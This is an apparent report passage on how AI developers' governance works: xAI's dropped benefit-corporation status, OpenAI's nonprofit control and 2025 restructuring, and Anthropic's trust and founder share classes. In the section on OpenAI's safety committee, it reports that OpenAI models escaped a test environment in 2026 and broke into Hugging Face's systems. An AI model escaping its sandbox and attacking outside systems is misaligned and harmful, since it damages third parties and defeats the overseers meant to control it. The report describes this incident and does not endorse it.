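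xAI is the one leading AI developer known to have given the status up, and it did so in Nevada, where the vote is harder to win. Accounts differ on when it became a benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute's date is April 2023, while International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* relayed a report of a filing in late November 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows that the company was formed on March 9 and had filed no amendment by the evening of April 14. So either the original charter already declared the status or xAI adopted it after that evening.

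The November filing gave the company's goal as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This is the definition of general public benefit in Nevada's statute, and every benefit corporation in the state has the same goal.

xAI dropped the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported the change the following year, citing records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. At the time of the change, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, whose leaders he accuses of betraying its charitable mission. If xAI followed the law, at least two-thirds of every class of its shares voted for the change. Its investors would therefore have known about it, while the public had to wait for somebody to look up the records.

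xAI held the status too briefly to disclose much anyway. If its financial year ended in December, it would have owed only one annual report, due around the end of April 2024, at most a few weeks before it gave up the status. The episode also shows the limit of a supermajority rule, which stops a minority of owners from dropping the mission but offers no protection when nearly all of them want to drop it.

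### Permission without compulsion

Law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024) that benefit corporations rely on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, which would do little to stop a company that treats the public as a "mere pretext". They expected PBC status to be a "fig leaf" at OpenAI if the company gave up its nonprofit form, as the press was then reporting it would. In their view, the important question is who chooses the directors, and the statute leaves that to stockholders unless the company arranges otherwise. Professor Dorff of UCLA similarly told Engadget that a PBC's private documents matter a great deal, since its charter, bylaws and shareholder agreements can protect the mission very strongly or hardly at all.

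These critics are right that the form does not compel directors to put safety first, but its defenders mostly claim that it frees directors who already want to. This matters when a safety measure will never pay off for stockholders. A conventional board would risk a lawsuit if it approved the $1 billion testing programme and recorded in its minutes that stockholders would lose $500 million, whereas a PBC's board could record its real reason for approving it. Directors who can be honest about their reasons in private may also find it easier to be honest in public, though nobody seems to have tested this.

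The form may also help a company resist a takeover. Under the Revlon doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case, a board selling its company must in some circumstances accept the highest bid. If one bidder offered $100 a share and another offered $90 with a promise to keep the safety team, a conventional corporation's board might have to take the higher offer. Dammann was fairly confident that the doctrine does not apply to PBCs, but Dorff noted that the courts had not yet ruled on it.

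This protection matters less to AI developers than it might seem. No hostile bidder can take over Anthropic or OpenAI while the Trust or the Foundation, respectively, chooses most of the board. xAI would not have needed benefit status for this protection either, because Nevada's legislature has rejected the Revlon doctrine for the state's corporations generally, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025). Benefit status could matter more as a fallback. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explained that if the special stock through which the Trust elects directors ever passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But they would be answering to a new owner, and their duty under those provisions gives them wide discretion.

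### What this means for safety disclosure

Neither state's law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, a system card or an incident report. A PBC could publish nothing about its models' dangers and still comply, as long as its directors had considered the matter and sent stockholders the required statement. The law protects directors who weigh the interests involved, whether they decide to publish a warning that reduces sales or decide not to publish one.

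A board could make the biennial statement a useful safety document by adopting specific objectives. If the objective were to publish every dangerous-capability test within 30 days of a model's release, the board would have to give stockholders objective facts about how often the company had done so. With a vaguer objective, such as "advancing responsible AI," it could fill the statement with research grants and partnerships.

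Listing also helps because anyone who buys one share of Anthropic becomes entitled to its statement, so in practice the company could hardly keep it from the public. OpenAI has few enough stockholders that its statement might stay private. But a developer can release several generations of models in the two years between statements, and a stockholder might read about a failed safeguard only after the company had withdrawn the model.

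## How a nonprofit controls OpenAI

The law gives directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses them. It has controlled the business since 2019 under two successive legal structures, and it nearly gave up control between the two.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products and no revenue. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the nonprofit $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than it expected to raise from donations.

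That year it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to bring in investors without giving them control. As OpenAI (2019) explained, investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

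The cap did little to change investors' incentives until the company became enormously valuable, as it might if it built AGI. Ignoring dilution from later share sales, someone who invested when the company was worth $3 billion would reach a cap of 100 times their investment only when it was worth $300 billion. Until then, they would gain as much from each increase in the company's value as they would in an ordinary company. After that, they would have nothing more to gain from rushing out a more powerful model.

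The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, came before their financial returns, and the paperwork opened with a large purple box to that effect. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI reserved the right to change these arrangements "as the world changes".

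### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Only the nonprofit's directors had the power to do this. Four of the six voted for it: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

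But the directors could not stop employees from leaving. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people.

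Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. If the board had refused, it might have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any staff. A former employee later testified that Altman's return had seemed the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating, according to a trial report on SarkariForms.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not make removal necessary.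 It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond to their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes it harder to separate trust from safety. Courthouse News reported that former directors said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The court never ruled on that allegation. WilmerHale's finding and the directors' testimony could both be true, because a board that relies on its chief executive to say which models have had a safety review has a safety problem if it stops believing the answers,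 even if it has no complaint about any particular product.

The directors gave staff almost no explanation and had no plan for a revolt, so I think it goes too far to treat the episode as proof that nonprofit control was worthless, as some people do.

The board might have kept the support of more employees if it had published evidence of a specific danger. Still, investors and employees had learned that together they could reverse a decision they had no vote on.

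### What investors asked for

Less than a year later, Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported that the valuation in a new funding round depended on whether OpenAI could change its structure and remove the profit cap. The round closed in October 2024 at $6.6 billion. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed the change within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, described the same condition differently, saying the investment would convert into debt. OpenAI had already spent about $7 billion that year on training models, so repayment would have been difficult.

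In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said it was proposing the change because, at this scale, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, although in 2019 it had presented much the same feature as a strength.

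SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms of a deal that the Japanese investment group signed on March 31, 2025. SoftBank would invest $10 billion in April. In December it would invest up to $30 billion more if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", or $10 billion more if it had not. Up to $20 billion of SoftBank's investment therefore depended on the recapitalization.

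An economic waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid, in what order and how much. SoftBank's published condition was therefore about how profits are divided and did not mention who appoints directors. Investors may also have wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but these terms did not require it.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI would still remove the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

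OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Delaware had also hired its own financial adviser to examine the deal. OpenAI did not concede that its earlier plan was unlawful. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) insisted in a letter to California's attorney general that it was complying with all its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

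The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

| | 2019 design | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the PBC's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value set by independent advisers | About 26% of the shares, plus a warrant for more |
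| What comes first in safety decisions | The Charter, ahead of investors' returns | No fixed priority: directors balance several interests | The mission alone |

Critics dispute whether the nonprofit received enough for giving up its claim to everything above the caps. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but it would get $2.6 trillion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out only $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing from that claim, but it would get $130 billion from the stake. The exchange therefore gives the nonprofit much less if payouts are very large and more if they are smaller. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What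 you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

According to OpenAI, the warrant will give the Foundation significant additional shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would narrow the gap. But the Foundation now gains from every rise in the share price, and would gain extra from one that large. The body that is supposed to stop a dangerous release therefore has a financial reason to allow it.

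### Who decides under the 2025 structure

Microsoft held about 27% of the company after the restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation. Other investors and current and former employees hold the remaining 47%. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's special Class N stock lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a material part of its assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors.

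*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, because Class N is separate from the 26% stake. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive. Someone else might therefore be able to remove a director, although only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

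The Foundation's board can also give up Class N. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that takes away its right to appoint directors. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so stopping such a change would probably mean going to court.

The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors. OpenAI's board could not reject the $1 billion testing programme on the grounds that stockholders would lose money.

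The rule may be easier to get around than it sounds. A director could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, or that delaying a model's release would let a less careful rival get ahead. Both arguments refer only to the mission and favour releasing the model. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions it counts as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

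The chief executive or a delegate normally decides on releases, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them by requiring extra safeguards or halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects.

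### One board or two

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer and must receive the same information as its directors.

This overlap means the Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties, which seems a weak remedy. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board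 decides who qualifies.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and the events of 2023 lend this argument some support. The directors who dismissed Altman misjudged how staff and investors would react. Directors who also oversee the business would probably know more about both groups, and they would hear about a safety problem sooner, though they might not act on it.

The conditions required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026, OpenAI instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has evaluated advanced models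 for the US government. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. California's condition refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone who was already serving in October 2025. On that reading, appointing a newcomer would not be enough, though doing so seems to achieve the same purpose.

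### Whether the committee has used its power

The committee has delayed releases, though it is not publicly known to have blocked one permanently. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up models on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

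This testimony is the best public evidence that nonprofit control affects what OpenAI does, but it is thin. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, could not find out when the committee acted or why. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. The public learned of the delays from sworn testimony in a lawsuit, so other interventions could easily have gone unreported.

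The committee faced a harder case in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". No public record shows whether anyone told the committee before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. The committee formally oversees development as well as release, but it can do little about a danger inside the company that nobody reports to it.

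It may also lack the staff to look for such dangers itself. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation could demand more help, because the memorandum obliges the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides how much that is if the two disagree. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

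### Challenges since the restructuring

OpenAI must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to explain when the committee had intervened and what it knew about the Hugging Face incident, though the memorandum does not require the report to cover either subject.

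Critics have also pointed out that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its mission, which earlier filings described as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had used the newer wording elsewhere since at least 2019, when it added that it would pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI. A tax filing also does not alter the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, on which the directors' duties depend.

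Some campaigners now hope that securities law will make OpenAI disclose more. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings, asking it to pause OpenAI's offering or attach conditions until the company fully discloses the risks that its structure creates for investors. Bracy, a member of the coalition, argues that buyers need to know that a nonprofit controls the company and must put its mission ahead of the share price. The coalition wants this disclosure to protect the mission, but investors have an interest in it too. Bracy also reports that California's attorney general, answering a public records request, confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, though the subject of the investigation is not public.

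Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission could have done more to change the structure. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). For the suit to be on time, the harm had to have occurred after a cut-off date between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk promised to appeal.

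For now, the two attorneys general are therefore the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission. By July 2026, the company had filed initial paperwork for its share offering, now postponed to 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the offering.

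## How a trust and the founders control Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and let investors in later, Anthropic began in 2021 as a public benefit corporation that investors could own. Its seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, added the Long-Term Benefit Trust two years later. In autumn 2026, shortly before going public, the company gave the founders a majority of the votes on general stockholder matters. Two groups can now outvote the investors: the trustees, who own no shares, and the founders, who each held shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

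### The Trust as Anthropic designed it

Public benefit status lets directors consider the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic did not think this was enough, so it created a new kind of stockholder with a special class of shares (Class T), which carry the right to elect directors and almost no claim on profits.

The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which pursues an aim instead of serving named beneficiaries, and its aim is the same as the company's. The lawyers who drafted it wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce its terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, any lawsuit would therefore come mainly from people with a financial interest in the company.

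Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global development and health charities; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. The company must also give the Trust advance notice of certain major decisions, but this does not give the Trust the power to block them.

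At first the Trust could elect one of five directors. It was to elect two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving the Trust a majority within four years. Investors from the 2023 funding round onwards got one seat between them.

The 2023 documents allowed three ways of changing the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe", and the majority it required would grow as the Trust's power did. An entry on the Longterm Wiki, which an AI model checked against a primary document, lists two alternative thresholds for this route before November 2025. One was 75% of the voting power, and the other involved majorities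 of the founders' and investors' shares.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement or the percentages required for a supermajority. Investors might never need to use the failsafe, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, partly answered this worry by saying that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so would not count towards the supermajority, but this did not settle who held the shares that would count.

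Law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter considered the same provision from the investors' side in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). They called it a "kill switch" and thought it sensible, since mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. They accepted that it also leaves the guardians less able to protect the mission.

### A majority on paper

The Trust was slow to use its power. According to an article that Stein-Perlman quoted, its share of the board was due to reach three of five seats in November 2024. Anthropic did not announce that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority until April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

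Even then, it is unclear which directors the company was counting as Trust-appointed. Stein-Perlman believed that in November 2024 the Trust gained control of the seat held by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and left her in it. If so, one of the "Trust-appointed" directors was a founder and senior executive. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had certainly chosen, left the board on May 22, 2026. By one commenter's count, his departure reduced the number of Trust-appointed directors to three out of six.

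The Trust also had vacancies. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job. By mid-2026, the same commenter counted only three trustees: Shah, the foreign policy specialist Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* described a five-member Trust in its coverage of the share offering.

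### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus set out this structure:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | General matters, at one vote a share; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
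| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes; a share generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of special matters | None |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

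The Class F share does not carry a fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the total, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explained. If holders of Class A have 7.5 billion votes, the Class F share has

7.5 billion × 50.1 / 49.9 ≈ 7.53 billion.

If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes to match. Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares at Meta don't protect him from dilution in this way, because his percentage of the votes falls whenever the company issues enough new stock to other people.

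Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share. Any four founders can therefore control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Chief executive Dario Amodei cannot control it alone. If the founders do not reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum, which gives ordinary investors influence.

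The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Added to the 50.1%, that comes to about 61% if they all vote the same way.

Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed reading of the prospectus. This gives the most influence to staff who have promised to give up the most money, presumably because they have less reason to put the share price first. The rule excludes employees who care about safety but have pledged nothing.

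### The offering

Fortune reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on June 1, 2026. It first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but demand was several times the shares on offer. On November 18 it priced the shares at $83, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). The offering was for 980 million shares and trading was to begin on November 19, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026).

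At that price the shares sold for $81.34 billion in total, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic before fees. Existing stockholders sold the other 23,648,646 shares. The seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares each, which accounts for all of these, so no other existing stockholder sold any. Each founder received about $280 million for only about 1.4% of their holding. The banks running the sale had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth another $12.2 billion.

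Seven technology companies also agreed to invest $26 billion at the same price in a private sale, which took the total for Anthropic to about $105.4 billion. Al-Ahed News' *Anthropic Sets Record $81.34 Billion IPO at $83 Per Share* (2026) named them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Each company, or the group it belongs to, makes chips or rents out computing power, so they stand to profit when AI developers train and run larger models, apart from any gain on the shares they bought.

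### Electing the board

The Trust appoints four of the seven board members, but Fried told DT Next that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of those appointments. Mowshowitz also called one of the seats "trickier" than the rest.

The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, a majority of one. If the founders can block its fourth choice, it can freely choose only three, the same number as the founders. Fried thought that the 2026 changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing the company's governance. That seems right as long as the Trust and the founders agree. If they disagreed, control of the board would probably depend on the Trust's fourth seat.

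The founders also have a say in the search for board candidates. Nasdaq does not require companies with a dominant stockholder, known as "controlled companies," to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, which was set up for the public benefit, elects most of the board. The Standard reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee.

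### Replacing the chief executive

The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even once its powers had fully phased in. Nothing in the 2026 prospectus gives it a direct power to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

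To remove Amodei, the trustees would have to go through the board. If the three directors whom the founders elect supported him, all four Trust-elected directors would have to vote for his removal. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director and ask the board to vote again. But if that director held the disputed seat, the founders might be able to block the replacement, and the motion would fail by four votes to three.

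This is slower than what happened at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors who distrusted Sam Altman could dismiss him themselves. When worried investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, Israel told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

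The extra step gives trustees time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do, but it also gives an executive time to organise resistance. It does not protect against a threat by nearly all of the staff to leave, which is what defeated OpenAI's board.

### Changing or removing the Trust

Summaries of the prospectus differ on how secure the Trust is. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Stokel-Walker wrote that changing the structure would be very difficult and require substantial agreement from several parties. Both could be right, since founders and employees are more than one party, and getting thousands of employees to agree might be hard. Which account is more accurate depends on the percentage the charter requires from each class.

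If the old 75% threshold applied to the general vote, the founders' 61% would not be enough, and they would also need about a third of the remaining votes. Outside investors would need the founders' support, because without the Class F share they could not reach even 50%. The real calculation is different, because the Class T share has its own amendment conditions and Class E gives employees votes on special matters.

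In 2023, the Trust's critics feared that investors would use the failsafe against trustees who cost them money. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees now have more reason to fear the founders, who run the company the trustees oversee. This shift is better for safety if the founders care more about it than investors do, but worse if the trustees ever need to restrain the founders, which is the most important case for a check on management.

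The public knows far more about how Anthropic is controlled than it did before the company decided to list. Stein-Perlman had been asking for this kind of information on the public's behalf since 2024. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that the full details of the kill switch were still not public. Five months later, Anthropic described its share classes and their voting rights because securities law required it to disclose them to prospective investors.

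### Who decides whether to release a model

Control of the board would matter less if management could release a dangerous model without asking the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI, but that expectation was not a rule.

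Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has required the company to tell the board and the Trust about problems. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's article quoted a version in which Anthropic promised to share its safety evaluation results promptly with both bodies. A designated staff member would also report to them every quarter on how well the company was keeping its commitments, including any failures. The trustees could therefore learn that a safeguard had failed, but they could stop a release only by influencing or replacing directors.

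Anthropic's board can intervene without a special rule because management answers to it. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, when Anthropic filed its prospectus. OpenAI's equivalent committee has written authority to halt a release and has formally requested delays at least twice. There is no comparable public testimony that Anthropic's directors have ever delayed a model.

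### Does insulation protect safety?

Anthropic defends giving its seven founders extra votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The practical argument is that safety work often costs money now and brings returns later, if at all. An investment fund that wanted faster growth could not replace Anthropic's directors for spending on that work. Nor could other stockholders have reversed the company's decision, eleven days after listing, to delay its next training run.

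Investors may not have wanted to interfere. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the offering and told DT Next that few asked about the company's governance. He expected Anthropic to choose safety over money and thought this might put some investors off. Investors still bought the shares at a price above the planned range, so perhaps they did not expect Anthropic to sacrifice much money for safety.

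Although Anthropic is insulated from shareholder votes, it still needs money from customers and investors. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which gives it more freedom than a developer that is running out of cash. But it has committed to about $895 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure, according to Al-Ahed News. It can pay for that only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing capital.

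The founders also have a great deal to gain from growth. After the offering, their holdings were worth about $139 billion, or roughly 9% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, before subtracting the cost of exercising some options. If releasing a model early raised the share price by 10%, each founder would be about $2 billion richer. The Trust's members have no such financial interest, but the founders decide the general vote. Glenn Davis, who runs the Council of Institutional Investors, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

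The Straits Times reported that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. If they keep the pledge, each would have about $4 billion left at the offering price, and the same 10% rise would be worth $400 million to each. The pledge weakens their financial motive but does not remove it. A founder who plans to give billions to charity may also want the shares to be worth more when the gift is made, so the pledge does not guarantee that the founders will be cautious.

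The founders would keep their voting majority after the gifts. Their Class F vote does not depend on how much stock they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, so the seven founders could still decide the general vote with under 2% of the company. They may also keep the votes from some donated stock. Financial Express reported that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes.

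The Trust is supposed to provide the independent check, but critics doubt that its members know enough to do so. Matheny and Christiano were the two trustees with the strongest backgrounds in AI safety, and none of the three trustees the commenter counted in mid-2026 specialized in keeping AI systems under control. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. However, a trustee's main job is to choose directors, and someone who has led a central bank may be good at judging whether executives are being straightforward. The trustees can also ask the company for resources, which might include expert advice. But they have to know what to ask about, and they depend on Anthropic for most of the answers.

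Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees, and noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about independence. The arrangement is also a gamble on the character of the founders, who hold their power for longer. Their power starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment after another 450 days, so the whole process lasts about a year and a half. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the founders' control.

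While the founders' voting control lasts, each founder would gain power as others leave. If Founder LLC keeps its majority rule as its membership shrinks, two of the last three members could direct 50.1% of the vote. Two of the current seven are brother and sister. Once the founders' control ends, Class A holders would elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. However, The Standard reported that the board would then also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder to replace quickly.

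## How commercial pressure gets past protective structures

Outside investors cannot vote out the boards of Anthropic or OpenAI. But both companies need money, skilled staff and enormous amounts of computing power, and whoever supplies these can threaten to stop. Many critics expect this dependence to weaken the companies' commitment to their missions, whatever their charters say. Their argument builds on an older puzzle about why shareholders of ordinary companies would let them cause harms the shareholders dislike.

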